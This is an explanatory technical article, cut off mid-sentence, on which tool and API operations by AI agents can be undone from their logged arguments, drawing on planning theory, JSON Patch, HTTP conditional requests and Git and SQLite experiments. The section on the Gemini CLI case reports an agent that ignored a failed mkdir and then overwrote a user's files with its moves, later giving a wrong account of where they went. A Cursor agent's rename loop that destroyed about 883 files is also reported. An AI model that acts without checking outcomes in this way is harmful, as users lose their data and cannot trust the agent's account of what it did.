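# Which API and Tool Operations Cannot Be Undone from Their Arguments Alone

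## What does it mean for an operation to have an inverse computable from its arguments?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other software by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, update a database row, start a virtual machine or send a message. Most of these tools do little more than call an API (application programming interface), the fixed set of operations that a service accepts from outside programs. When an agent makes a mistake, whether someone can undo it from the record of the agent's calls depends on the operation. Some calls contain everything needed to reverse them. Others overwrite data that appears nowhere in the call, create an object whose name the service generates and the call does not include, or cause something in the world that no further call can undo.

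A tool call involves arguments, a response and a change of state. The caller supplies the arguments, such as a product number and a quantity. The service returns a response to the agent's context, perhaps a new identifier or an error message. The state change affects remote resources, such as database rows or account balances, mostly out of the agent's view. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from failed operations, describes tool calls this way. The old contents of a row are part of the state, and the service doesn't have to include them in the response.

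*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that rolls back an agent's work after an error. It logs the tool and its parameters before the tool runs, marks the entry as pending, and adds the result when the tool returns. To undo the work, it looks for a compensating tool for each logged call and fills in that tool's parameters from the original call's inputs and outputs. If a crash occurs before the result is recorded, the log contains only the inputs. *UndoBench* includes such a failure, in which the remote change commits but the connection drops before the acknowledgement arrives, so the agent cannot tell whether there is anything to undo.

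A log of this kind, without the results, is a command log. It records what the caller asked for, whereas a before-image is a copy of the affected data taken just before the operation ran. If a call sets the stock of product 81 to 20, the command log holds "set stock, product 81, 20" and the before-image holds "product 81, stock 12". Anyone with the before-image can restore the 12 without understanding the operation. With only the command log, they would have to work out the earlier state from what the operation does, which may be impossible. Before-images require more work and storage, since the system must read and store data before every change, and the copy for a bulk delete may be as large as the original data. Restoring a before-image can also erase later changes. If a customer buys three units between an "add 5" and its undo, writing back the old figure erases the sale, whereas subtracting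 5 preserves it.

### The test

With its arguments a fixed, an operation is a function fₐ that maps each prior state s to a later state fₐ(s). An inverse computable from the arguments is a function gₐ, built from a alone, such that gₐ(fₐ(s)) = s for every state s in which the operation could have run. Such a function exists exactly when fₐ never maps two different prior states to the same result. If fₐ mapped two different states s₁ and s₂ to the same result t, gₐ would have to return both s₁ and s₂ for the single input t, which no function can do. If each result comes from only one prior state, gₐ is the function that maps the result back to that state.

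Suppose a product's stock is either 12 or 17, but we don't know which. The call "add 5" changes it to 17 or 22, and subtracting 5 restores the original figure in either case. The call "set to 20" changes it to 20 in both cases, so the original figure can't be calculated from the product number, the word "set" and the number 20. The log entries for the two calls look equally complete, but the entry for "set to 20" lacks the information needed to reverse it. A more capable agent would not be able to recover the original figure from that entry either.

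| Stock before | After "add 5" | After "set to 20" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17 | 20 |
| 17 | 22 | 20 |

(Rounding, upper limits and calls that happen to change nothing can make even an innocent-looking operation merge two states.)

Even when an inverse exists mathematically, the caller needs an API call, or a sequence of them, that performs it. *Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in building an undo facility for Amazon's cloud. An administrator cannot restore the infrastructure by copying a saved snapshot back into place, and has to reach the old configuration through the operations the provider offers. A call may have no direct reverse, or may take several calls to reverse. Operation names are also a poor guide to whether one call can undo another. The same group's earlier *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*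 (2012) notes that attaching a disk volume to a running machine is no problem, but detaching it might be.

Tool descriptions usually don't provide this information either. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a developer flag a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these flags do not declare an inverse. The system in *Robust Agent Compensation* assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects, so it treats a deletion as having none if nobody has defined a compensation for it.

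### Uniform reversibility

The closest theory comes from AI planning, the study of how to compute sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) looked for a sequence of actions that returns an agent to the state it was in before it acted. They stress that this differs from ordinary planning with the old state as the goal, because the old state is generally unknown. An operator with a command log but no backup has the same problem.

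Their solution is a reverse plan, a sequence of actions that restores the old state, whatever it was. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, later named this property uniform reversibility and treated it as a special case of a broader notion, in which every state must have a way back but the way back may differ between states. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, call an action universally uniformly reversible when one reverse plan works for every state in which the action can run, which is the planning equivalent of "undoable from the arguments".

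Suppose an agent sends the command "set colour to red" to a lamp that was blue, green or white. By the broader definition, the action is reversible because one call can restore any of those colours. But the call needed depends on the previous colour, and the command contains only "red". The broader definition allows that call to be chosen after looking at the prior state, which the log reader doesn't have.

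This distinction is easy to miss when applying the planning definition of reversibility to agents. *POLAR* (2026), which scores tool calls by how reversible they are, builds on the classical definition that an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the initial state. "Set to 20" passes that test if the stock was 12, since "set to 12" would restore it, but it fails the uniform test because the call needed to restore the stock depends on its previous value.

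A single parameter can determine whether an operation can be undone from its arguments, whether or not its result is predictable. Eiter, Erdem and Faber's *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* defines an action in a toy world of blocks, throw(B, L, L1), which throws block B from location L towards location L1. The block may land anywhere, but carry(B, L) puts it back, because the arguments of throw include the old location, L. The carrying action is perfectly reliable, but it can't be reversed from its own arguments because carry(B, L) names only the block and its destination. A variant that also takes the old location, carry2(B, L, L1), can be reversed by swapping the two locations.

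Chrpa and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. An action has a precondition, which fixes the values some variables must have before it can run, and effects, which assign new values. Provided that the precondition covers every variable the action changes, and that each variable has at least two possible values, an action is universally uniformly reversible if and only if it has a reverse plan that touches only variables in that precondition. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, prove the corresponding result for actions with parameters, using the same reasoning as the stock example. If two states differ only in one fact that the precondition leaves open but the action or its reverse plan overwrites, running the action and then the reverse plan takes both to the same state, which can match at most one of the starting states.

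An API call that overwrites a value can be undone from its arguments when the call itself shows what the old value was. "Change the stock from 12 to 20" can be undone because the service rejects the call unless the stock is 12, but "set the stock to 20" can't because it doesn't include the old value.

Chrpa and colleagues use trucks as an example. The action drive(A, B) requires the truck to be at A, so its old position is known. If the road is one-way but a route runs from B through C to A, driving that route is the reverse plan. If no route leads back, the action is irreversible even though no information was lost, just as an API operation is irreversible when the API has no call that can undo it. They then add parking, so a truck can drive only to a free location and occupies it on arrival. The same reverse plan now works only if C is free, which drive(A, B) never checked. Many real undo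 procedures are conditional in this way.

The theorem is less general than the test with fₐ. Effects in this formalism are fixed values, so "add 5" is a family of actions, one for each starting level of stock. The theorem therefore applies to operations that overwrite a value, and arithmetic on the current value needs the test with fₐ.

### How hard the property is to decide

Checking whether an action is reversible is very hard in general. Morak and colleagues showed in 2020 that this problem, like planning itself, is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially in the size of the input. Limiting the length of the reverse plan does not remove the difficulty, since the problem is then harder than planning under the same limit. Checking a proposed inverse is easier than finding one. For a single reverse action, Eiter and colleagues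 put the check in the class coNP, where a "no" has a short proof, in this case one state from which the proposed inverse fails.

APIs resemble planning with parameters more than planning with fixed actions, since "delete file x" stands for as many operations as there are files. Here the results, which Morak and colleagues presented in July 2026, depend on how much one asks:

| Question about an operation with parameters | Difficulty |
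|---|---|
| Is it reversible in all states meeting an arbitrary logical condition? | Undecidable |
| The same, for a fixed finite set of objects | ExpSpace-complete |
| Does one reverse plan work in every state? | Decidable in PSpace |
| The same, with a reverse plan of polynomial length | Decidable in NP |

Having a universal reverse plan is the most demanding property, but it is also the easiest to decide. The operation's own precondition must fix everything relevant, so testing one instance with placeholder objects gives an answer that holds for every file, truck or account.

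These are worst cases, and checking has been easier in practice. Weber and colleagues modelled 35 cloud operations and checked the whole set by solving 1,330 planning problems in 11.0 seconds. For each operation, each relevant prior state and each possible later state, a planner looks for a plan that leads from the later state back to the prior one. If it finds none, the operation counts as not undoable. However, someone first had to write down what each operation does to each resource, which is probably the larger job. The planner is also given the prior state, which at rollback time comes from a checkpoint that the user made beforehand. A positive result therefore applies only to users who saved the prior state, and does not show that an operation can be undone from the commands alone.

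### Three reasons and four categories

An operation's arguments may not yield an inverse for one of three reasons. The operation may have destroyed information, as "set to 20" does by overwriting the old value. The arguments may not identify what to undo. For example, an agent can cancel a purchase order it created, but the cancelling call takes an order number, which the service chose after the creation call's arguments were fixed. Finally, the effect may have left the system. Restoring the sender's database doesn't remove an email from the recipient's inbox.

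*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do at run time, gives further examples of effects that the agent's own system cannot reverse alone: a post in a public channel, a blockchain transaction, and the deletion of a file in a remote store that the system does not control. Such effects allow at most compensation, a later action that offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical applications, cites a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, which leaves the recipient having read two messages instead of none.

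Sorting operations by what the undo requires gives four categories:

| Category | What the undo requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undoable from the arguments | The logged command | Add 5 to the stock |
| Undoable from the response | The command and something the call returned | Create an order, where the service returns its number |
| Undoable only with saved prior state | Data found in neither the arguments nor the response | Set the stock to 20 |
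| Compensable at best | No call restores the earlier state | Email the supplier |

An operation's category depends on how a particular API implements it. A "set" call that returns the value it replaced can be undone using the response. If an order system lets the caller choose the order number and rejects numbers already in use, creating an order can be undone from the arguments. The last category is qualified with "at best" because some effects can be neither undone nor usefully compensated for.

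Recent work on agents mostly classifies effects by other criteria. *UndoBench* sorts them into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose instructions change while they are working, defines a compensable action as one that has no exact inverse but can be followed by another action that leaves the world acceptable under the new instructions. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, an effect on a single object is reversible if the system has a recent snapshot of that object and can return it to its prior state without outside help. By that definition, overwriting a stock figure is reversible. The definition is sensible for designing a system that takes snapshots, but it is of little use to someone who has only a list of past commands, because it counts both "add 5" and "set to 20" as reversible, and that person can undo only the first.

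### What counts as state

We have not yet defined what the prior state includes. If it includes everything the service stores, almost no operation that writes data can be undone. Adding 5 to a stock count and then subtracting 5 restores the count, but the record has a new modification time, its version counter is two higher, and the audit trail has two more entries. Services design these items to move only forwards, and an audit trail that an undo could erase would be an unreliable record of what happened.

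Weber and colleagues encountered this problem with virtual machines. An undo may fail to restore properties such as the resource identifier, the dynamic IP address and the creation timestamp, even when the two operations seem to be opposites, like stopping and starting a machine. They concluded that restoring every property is infeasible in many scenarios and often unnecessary. For example, someone who undoes a change in the number of web servers can safely ignore when the servers were created. Their method has the user list the properties that must be restored, removes the others from the model, and then checks whether the operations are undoable. In the notation above, this means choosing a function p that picks out the part of the state that matters and requiring p(gₐ(fₐ(s))) = p(s) instead of gₐ(fₐ(s)) = s.

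Whether an operation counts as reversible can depend on the choice of p. *Revisable by Design* leaves the tokens and clock time that an agent consumes out of the state, as sunk costs with no bearing on rollback, which seems right for most purposes. A more debatable case is the shopping agent in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), which attaches costs to reversal. Removing an item from the cart costs 1. Once an order has shipped, getting back to a full cart means returning the item (10), searching again (1) and adding it again (1), for a total of 12 if all goes well. If the item keeps going out of stock, the cost has no upper bound. But placing an order counts as reversible only because the model's states describe the purchasing status and nothing else. If they also included the seller's shipping expenses or the buyer's card statement,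 no sequence of actions would restore the original state.

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, by Daum, Torralba and colleagues, also considers an even weaker requirement: that an agent can always return to a state at least as good as the one it left. That may be all an operator wants, but someone then has to define "at least as good."

A workable convention is to count as state whatever callers read and act on through the API, and to exclude timestamps, version counters and audit entries. The four categories are based on this convention. It fails when another program relies on an excluded item. Even if the stock figure is back to what it was before, a backup tool that compares modification times will copy the "restored" record again, and a client that sends the old version number with its next write will get an error.

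## Which operations can be undone from the command alone?

Operations that can be undone from their arguments alone add or move something, and the arguments name what they add or move. The inverse removes the addition or reverses the move. Each operation can be undone this way only if the prior state met a certain condition, and many APIs run the call even when it did not.

| Operation | Inverse | Condition | What goes wrong otherwise |
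|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to the stock | Subtract 5 | Exact arithmetic, no upper limit | With a cap of 100, 97 and 98 both become 100 |
| Subtract 5 from the stock | Add 5 | The stock was at least 5, or may go negative | With a floor at zero, 3 and 4 both become 0 |
| Rename "draft" to "final" | Rename "final" to "draft" | Nothing had the name "final" | The older "final" may be gone |
| Attach disk D to machine M | Detach D from M | D was free | If D was already on M, the undo takes it away |
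| Detach disk D from machine M | Attach D to M | D was on M with default settings | D comes back without its read-only setting |
| Add label "urgent" to ticket 7 | Remove "urgent" from ticket 7 | The ticket lacked the label | The undo removes someone else's label |
| Remove label "urgent" from ticket 7 | Add "urgent" to ticket 7 | The ticket had the label | The undo adds a label that was never there |
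| Create table "orders" | Drop table "orders" | No table had that name | The undo erases the older table |
| Insert a value at an empty path in a JSON document | Remove the value at that path | The path was empty | The old value is gone |

### Rounding and limits

Adding 5 does not always undo "subtract 5" if the service stops a stock count at zero, which programmers call saturation. Counts of 3 and 5 both become zero, and adding 5 then gives 5 in both cases. A service that rejects the call when the count is below 5 avoids this problem, because every count it accepts gives a different result.

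Rounding also gives different starting values the same result, but this is harder to notice. If a shop cuts prices by 10% and rounds to the nearest cent, with half cents going up, 5 cents becomes 4.5 and rounds to 5, while 6 cents becomes 5.4 and also rounds to 5. The same thing happens to every pair of adjacent prices ending in 5 and 6, because adding 10 cents to the old price adds exactly 9 to the new one. Dividing the new price by 0.9 and rounding recovers most of the old prices, so the error is easy to miss in testing, but $19.95 comes back as $19.96.

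A 10% price rise has no such problem. Old prices that are one cent apart end up 1.1 cents apart before rounding, so rounding can't merge them, and dividing by 1.1 and rounding recovers every price. (Cutting the new price by 10% doesn't, since that takes $1.00 to $1.10 and then to $0.99.)

Even addition can round large numbers. Many programs store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format that can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ in this format leaves it unchanged, so subtracting 1 afterward gives 2⁵³ − 1 rather than the original number.

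### Calls that change nothing

Adding a label to a ticket that already has it usually succeeds and does nothing. Suppose an agent adds "urgent" to 50 tickets, and a colleague had already marked 8 of them urgent. The log contains 50 entries that differ only in the ticket number. Removing the label from all 50 restores 42 tickets but also removes the colleague's label from the other 8. If the service reported whether each label was new, the agent could undo the operation using the response.

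Undoing a disk attachment can fail in the same way. Some services will also move a disk that is in use on another machine when asked to attach it. The command specifies only the new machine, so detaching the disk leaves it unattached instead of returning it to the old one.

Undoing "create if missing" can do more damage, because its apparent inverse is a deletion. In SQL, CREATE TABLE fails if the name is taken, whereas CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS succeeds and leaves the existing table alone. Dropping the table to undo the second command may therefore erase years of rows that the agent never touched. Similarly, the Unix command mkdir -p a/b/c creates whichever of the three nested directories are missing, and you can't tell from the command how many it created.

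### Insertions and moves in JSON Patch

Most web APIs exchange data in JSON, a text format that builds documents from objects, which have named members, and arrays, which have numbered elements. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch* (Bryan and Nottingham, 2013) defines standard operations for changing part of a JSON document, precisely enough to show when each operation cannot be undone from the command alone.

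The "add" operation inserts an element into an array and shifts the later elements along, so removing the element at the same position always undoes it. In an object, "add" creates a member if none has that name and otherwise replaces the member's value. Only the creation can be undone from the arguments. The path /items/1 doesn't show whether "items" is an array or an object, because "1" could be a position or a member name.

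Appending to an array can't be undone from the command alone, even though it destroys no information. An append uses a dash in place of a position, and "remove" has no matching way to refer to the last element, so whoever writes the undo has to look up the array's current length first.

A "move" specifies both the old and the new location, so swapping them reverses it unless it overwrote a value. Within an array, for example, moving element 1 of "all, grass, cows, eat" to position 3 gives "all, cows, eat, grass", and moving element 3 to position 1 restores the original order. A move can overwrite a value because the standard defines it as a removal followed by an "add", which replaces any existing object member at the new location. Renaming a file onto an existing one can do the same.

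Bryan and Nottingham's document includes a sample patch of six operations on the object at /a/b, which has a member c. The table lists the operations in order, and an undo would reverse them from last to first.

| Operation | Inverse | Does the patch establish the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Test that c is "foo" | None needed | |
| Remove c | Add c with the value "foo" | Yes, the test shows the old value |
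| Add c with a two-item list | Remove c | Yes, c was absent after the removal |
| Replace c with 42 | Replace c with the list | Yes, the patch itself supplied the list |
| Move c to d | Move d to c | No, d may have existed |
| Copy d to e | Remove e | No, e may have existed |

A removal or replacement on its own would lack the old value, but here the preceding operations supply it. The last two operations could overwrite existing members d and e, whose old values aren't in the patch. JSON Patch can't test directly that a member is absent, but its test operation treats two objects as equal only if they have the same number of members. Testing that /a/b equals an object whose only member is c, with the value "foo", therefore rules out d and e and makes the patch undoable from its arguments. The caller has to know the object's full contents beforehand.

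### Strict preconditions

A strict precondition makes the service refuse a call unless a certain condition holds. If "create orders" succeeds only when nothing named "orders" exists, "delete orders" undoes every successful call.

File systems offer this as exclusive creation. According to the manual page *open(3p)*, a program that opens a file with the flags O_CREAT and O_EXCL gets an error if the file exists. No other thread making the same kind of call can act between the check and the creation. If a program instead checks and creates in separate steps, another program can create the file in between. The call also fails if the path is a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another path. Without that rule, the new file could appear at the link's destination, and deleting the path given in the command would remove the link but not the file.

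Web APIs have conditional requests, in which the server tests a precondition before acting (Fielding and Reschke, 2014, *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*). *HTTP Semantics* has since replaced that document (RFC Editor, 2022). If an upload includes the header `If-None-Match: *`, the server carries it out only if nothing exists at that address. Amazon's object store, S3, supports this header. According to AWS, an upload fails with a "412 Precondition Failed" error if an object already has the name, and if several such uploads compete for one name, the first to finish succeeds and the later ones fail. Operators can also use a storage policy to require the header for uploads, so they don't have to rely on agents to include it. AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* explains how.

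The log must record which calls failed. If "create orders" was refused because the table already existed, undoing it by deleting "orders" destroys that table. Recording whether each call succeeded takes one extra bit per call, which a log written before the call runs can't include.

### Why designs that are good for retries are often bad for undo

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. For web requests, MDN's *Idempotent* defines this by the intended effect on the server. PUT, which stores content at an address, and DELETE are idempotent. POST, which many APIs use to create things, and PATCH, which makes partial changes, are not guaranteed to be. A client that loses its connection can safely repeat an idempotent request without knowing whether the first attempt arrived.

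If an operation can run in any state and is idempotent, it can't be undone from its arguments alone unless it never changes anything. Call the operation f, so f(f(s)) = f(s) for every state s. If it had an inverse g, with g(f(s)) = s for every s, applying g to both sides of the first equation would give f(s) = s. "Set the stock to 20", "add the label" and "create if missing" are all safe to repeat, but none can be undone from their arguments alone. "Add 5" and "toggle the flag" can be, but an accidental repeat adds 10 in total or puts the flag back where it started.

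The proof assumes that the operation can run again on its own result. A strict create can't, because the name is already in use. Further attempts fail without changing anything, so repeated attempts have the same effect on the server as one, and the successful attempt can still be undone. But the client may not know which attempt succeeded. If it loses the first response and gets a 412 error on the retry, either its own first attempt created the object or someone else had already done so. Deleting the object to undo the create could therefore destroy someone else's object.

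A better solution is for the server to recognise retries. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2024) proposes a standard header containing a key that identifies the request. The client sends the same key when it retries, so the server applies "add 5" only once, and subtracting 5 still undoes it.

### Experiments with Git and SQLite

*Can You Undo It?* tested several plausible inverses on Git, a program that records the history of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database engine. The experiments ran six unmodified tools through 16 scenarios on a local machine with synthetic data. Each scenario used one text sample in the plain English alphabet and one containing other Unicode characters. The paper is a preprint by two authors at a small lab, who chose the scenarios to probe particular claims about recovery. The results therefore show that certain undo procedures fail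 under certain conditions, but not how often they fail in real use. A full repeat reproduced every outcome, as expected from deterministic programs.

Git stores history as a chain of commits, each a saved version of the project. Before committing, a user stages changes, which copies them into a holding area. The usual way to undo a commit is a soft reset to the commit before it, which, according to Git's documentation, moves the current position in the history without touching the staging area or the working files. For an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored everything the experiment measured, even when the staged and working versions of the file differed. The measurements covered the newest commit on the branch, the staging area, the working file and any markers of an unfinished merge, but not Git's internal movement log, leftover objects or timestamps.

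The same soft reset failed to undo a commit that completed a merge. Git keeps three marker files while a merge is pending and removes them on commit. One of them identifies the other commit in the merge. The reset restored the branch, staging area and files but not the markers, so Git no longer treated the files as part of a merge. Committing again would create an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch. The paper's own tool registry had classed the commit tool as restorable because of this undo. A longer procedure might still work, since the abandoned commit contains the link to the other branch.

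Unstaging a file also has an apparent inverse, since the manual page *git-reset(1)* describes resetting a file as "the opposite of" adding it. In the experiment, adding the file again after a reset restored the staging area if all the file's changes had been staged, but not if the user had kept editing after staging. Suppose the last commit holds version A, the staging area B and the working file C. The reset replaces B with A in the staging area, and adding the file again stages C. B cannot be recovered from the command, which contains only the file's name.

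In SQLite, dropping a newly created table restored the database's tables and rows, except when the table was the database's first with an AUTOINCREMENT column. Such a column numbers new rows without reusing old numbers, and SQLite keeps count in an internal table called sqlite_sequence, which remained, empty, after the drop. The caller can't remove it, and *autoinc.test* in SQLite's test suite checks that trying to drop it produces an error. The leftover table is harmless to most programs, but a program that lists every table in the database would now include it.

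The last tool updated database rows. Databases group changes into transactions, and the ROLLBACK command discards the changes in a transaction that hasn't yet finished. This tool committed its transaction before returning, so a later ROLLBACK had no open transaction to discard. A caller who can act only between tool calls therefore can't use ROLLBACK to undo the tool's changes. A reverse update restored the old values when they had been saved beforehand.

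### When someone else has written since

These inverses are guaranteed to be exact only if they run before anything else changes the affected data. Suppose the agent applies f to state s, someone else then makes a change h, and the agent runs the inverse g. The state is now g(h(f(s))), but it should be h(s), with only the other person's change applied. The two are equal if g and h give the same result in either order, because then g(h(f(s))) = h(g(f(s))) = h(s). Addition and subtraction meet this condition, so subtracting 5 to undo an addition of 5 preserves a sale made in the meantime. The undo can still fail if the value has a limit, such as stock that can't go below zero. If the stock was 2, the agent mistakenly added 5 and customers then bought 6 units, the recorded stock is 1, and subtracting 5 would give −4.

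Inverses that refer to a position are especially fragile. Suppose an agent inserts x at position 1 of an array "a, b", giving "a, x, b", and someone then inserts y at the front. Removing the element at position 1 now deletes a and leaves x. *Can You Undo It?* found the same problem with a Git reset. After another contributor had committed, resetting to "one commit before the latest" removed that contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file stayed on disk.

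The database result is worse because a test that only compares the state before the agent's action with the state after the undo would score the data loss as a perfect recovery. After the agent created a table, another writer inserted a row, and dropping the table erased that row. The database then matched its initial state exactly in both samples.

A guard can prevent such losses by letting the undo run only if the data is still as the agent left it. In the Git experiment, the guard checked the branch's newest commit, and in the table experiment it checked for later changes. Both guards blocked the undo, which preserved the other writer's work. Some operations have a built-in guard. For example, the Unix command rmdir deletes a directory only if it is empty, so using it to undo a directory's creation can't erase files that someone has since put there.

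Web APIs often use an ETag as the guard, a short string that a service attaches to each state of an object. The client sends the ETag back in an If-Match header, and the server compares it with the current one. OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, recommends this check in its API guidance to prevent lost updates, with the server returning a 412 error if the tags differ. AWS's *Add preconditions to S3 operations with conditional requests* describes deletions that check whether an object is unchanged, which is the guard that undoing an upload needs. A caller with only the arguments doesn't have the ETag, because it must come from the response to the agent's write or from a read soon afterwards.

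The arguments sometimes provide a substitute, because they include the value the agent wrote. To undo the insertion of x at position 1, a JSON Patch can first test that position 1 still contains x and then remove it. If the test fails, the server changes nothing, because a PATCH request applies either all of its operations or none. The SQLite experiment used a similar condition in its reverse updates. If another writer had since changed the same row, the reverse update matched no rows and the newer value stayed in place. Later changes to other rows didn't block the undo and weren't affected by it.

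Comparing values can't detect every later write. If one person changes the stock from 20 to 15 and another deliberately sets it back to 20, the value matches the expected 20, so the guard allows an undo that overrides the second person's decision. A version number that rises with every write would detect these writes. But an "urgent" label looks the same whether the agent added it or found it there, so no guard on the current state can distinguish the two cases.

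The check and the undo also have to be a single operation. If a program checks the newest commit and then resets the branch in a separate step, another commit can arrive in between. The experiments ran all the writers one after another, so they didn't test for this.

When a guard blocks an undo, the agent's mistake stays in place. *Can You Undo It?* compared ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file, using a saved copy of the original and four variants of the text. If someone had since edited a different paragraph, restoring the whole file erased that later edit in all four cases. A guard that allowed the undo only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit left both edits in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits affected the same line, the merge also stopped,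 and someone had to decide which text to keep.

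## Why can deletes, overwrites and truncation not be undone from the command?

Deletes, overwrites and truncation remove existing data, and the command usually identifies that data only by its location, such as a path, a key or a search condition. For example, `rm report.txt` is the same command whether the file contains a shopping list or a year's accounts. Someone reading the log later can see where the data was, but has to get the data itself from somewhere else. An addition can be undone from the command because the command contains what was added.

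### Files

On Unix systems, programs delete a file by calling unlink, which removes the file's name from a directory. According to the Linux manual, the system frees the contents once the file has no other names and no program has it open. The log entry records the path but not the contents, owner or permissions. The contents remain if the file has a second name elsewhere on the disk (a hard link), and on Linux an administrator can copy them out while a program still has the file open. But the command doesn't include the second name or identify the program, so someone has to know to look for them.

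Deleting a directory loses the names of the files in it as well as their contents. After `rm -r project`, the log has only the directory's name. If the agent types `rm *.tmp`, a log of what it typed has only the pattern, because the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, replaces the pattern with the matching names before it starts rm. A log of the arguments rm received has every name.

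Truncation sets a file's length. Cutting a 250-byte file to 100 bytes destroys the last 150 bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so 256¹⁵⁰ different 250-byte files would all become the same 100-byte file. The command `truncate -s 100 data` also doesn't show that the old length was 250.

Lengthening the 250-byte file to 400 bytes loses far less, because the original bytes stay intact and only the original length is missing from the log. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix system calls, the system fills the new part with zero bytes. You can recover the original length by finding where the zeros at the end begin, unless the original file also ended in zeros, as some binary files do.

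GNU `truncate` also accepts relative sizes. `truncate -s -150 data` undoes `truncate -s +150 data`, but lengthening the file can't undo shortening it, because it puts 150 zero bytes where the old bytes were.

A program can also empty a file just by opening it with the flag O_TRUNC, which cuts an existing file to length zero. The shell does this before it starts a command whose output is sent to a file with `>`. `sort names.txt > names.txt` therefore leaves an empty file, because the names are gone before sort tries to read them. If the agent misspells "sort", the shell reports that it can't find the command, but it has usually emptied the file already, so a log that marks the call as failed with nothing to undo would be wrong.

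With the shell's noclobber option set, `>` fails if the file already exists, so a successful redirection creates a new file, and deleting that file undoes it. Appending with `>>` destroys nothing. For example, `printf 'done\n' >> log.txt` adds five bytes, and removing the last five restores the file if it already existed and nobody has written to it since. But when a program generates the appended text, the command doesn't show how many bytes to remove.

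Copying or renaming onto an existing file destroys that file's contents, and the log contains only the two paths. After `mv new.txt old.txt`, moving the file back restores new.txt but leaves nothing at old.txt. If the overwritten file had a second name (a hard link), its old contents survive a rename under that name, because a rename replaces only the name. The usual cp command rewrites the contents of the existing file, so the second name then leads to the new text too. Linux also offers a rename that swaps two files, and running the same swap again undoes it because both files still exist.

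Coding agents often edit files with an operation that takes an old and a new piece of text. One example is str_replace in Anthropic's text editor tool, which should fail unless the old text matches exactly one place in the file. Swapping the two texts usually undoes the edit. But suppose an agent changes `limit = 10` to `limit = 20` in a file that already has a line `limit = 20` further down. The file now has two identical lines, and the arguments don't show which one to change back. If the new text is empty, the arguments include the deleted text but not its position. A tool that writes the whole file takes only the new text, so its arguments don't include any of the lines it replaced.

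### The Gemini CLI case

The effect of `mv report.txt archive` depends on what "archive" is. If it is a directory, the command moves the file into it. If nothing has that name, the command renames the file to "archive". If it is another file, the command overwrites it. In July 2025 a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, reported losing almost all the files in a folder because the agent expected to move them into a directory, but its commands renamed and overwrote files instead.

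WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) follows the post-mortem that the user, product manager Anuraag Gupta, published on 25 July. Gupta asked Gemini to rename the current directory and move his coding experiments from it into a new subdirectory, which Slashdot names as "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini replied that it couldn't rename the directory it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

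It ran mkdir to create the folder. The command failed, but Gemini carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one after another to the folder's path. With no folder there, the Windows move command renamed the first file to the folder's name. The next file got the same name and replaced it, and so on through the list. With three files and a shorter folder name, the sequence looks like this:

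| Command | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | a.txt, b.txt, c.txt |
| Move a.txt to "project" | A file "project" with the contents of a.txt; b.txt, c.txt |
| Move b.txt to "project" | A file "project" with the contents of b.txt; c.txt |
| Move c.txt to "project" | A file "project" with the contents of c.txt |

When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked Gemini to revert its actions. It tried to recover the files from the folder, which had never existed, and failed. Anyone working from the commands alone would probably have tried the same thing, since moving files into a new folder looks like it destroys nothing. Even someone who understood what had happened could have recovered only the last file by reversing the renames. In the example, renaming "project" back to c.txt leaves nothing to rename to b.txt.

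According to WinBuzzer, Gupta concluded that Gemini never checked whether the folder existed after running mkdir. A log of each call's true outcome would have revealed that the destination folder for the moves did not exist, but it would not have contained the lost files.

The explanation comes from Gupta, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* gives the same sequence, but as his report. A Hacker News comment, copied on frontpage, quotes his caveat that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and had analysed the failure with AI help. Gemini gave him a different explanation, that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. Gupta's account also needs a reason why no prompt stopped the agent, because Microsoft's documentation says that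 the move command asks before overwriting a file unless it runs in a batch script or with an option that turns the prompt off.

A user of the coding tool Cursor described a similar loss on a Mac in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, also unverified. The agent wrote a loop that used a feature of the bash shell to build each new file name from parts of the old one. The Mac was running zsh, where those parts came out empty, so every file got the same new name and each rename overwrote the previous file, leaving one image out of about 883. A log of the loop as the agent wrote it would look like 883 harmless renames, but a log of the individual mv commands would at least show the same destination 883 times.

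### Updates and deletes in databases

In SQL, the UPDATE command sets column values in every row that meets a condition, and DELETE removes every row that meets one. If an agent sets the price of every product in the category "mugs" to $10, the condition still matches those rows afterwards because their category hasn't changed, but the command doesn't contain their old prices.

When the condition tests the column that the command changes, the problem is different. Suppose a table has 10 orders, 3 open and 7 closed, and an agent runs this command:

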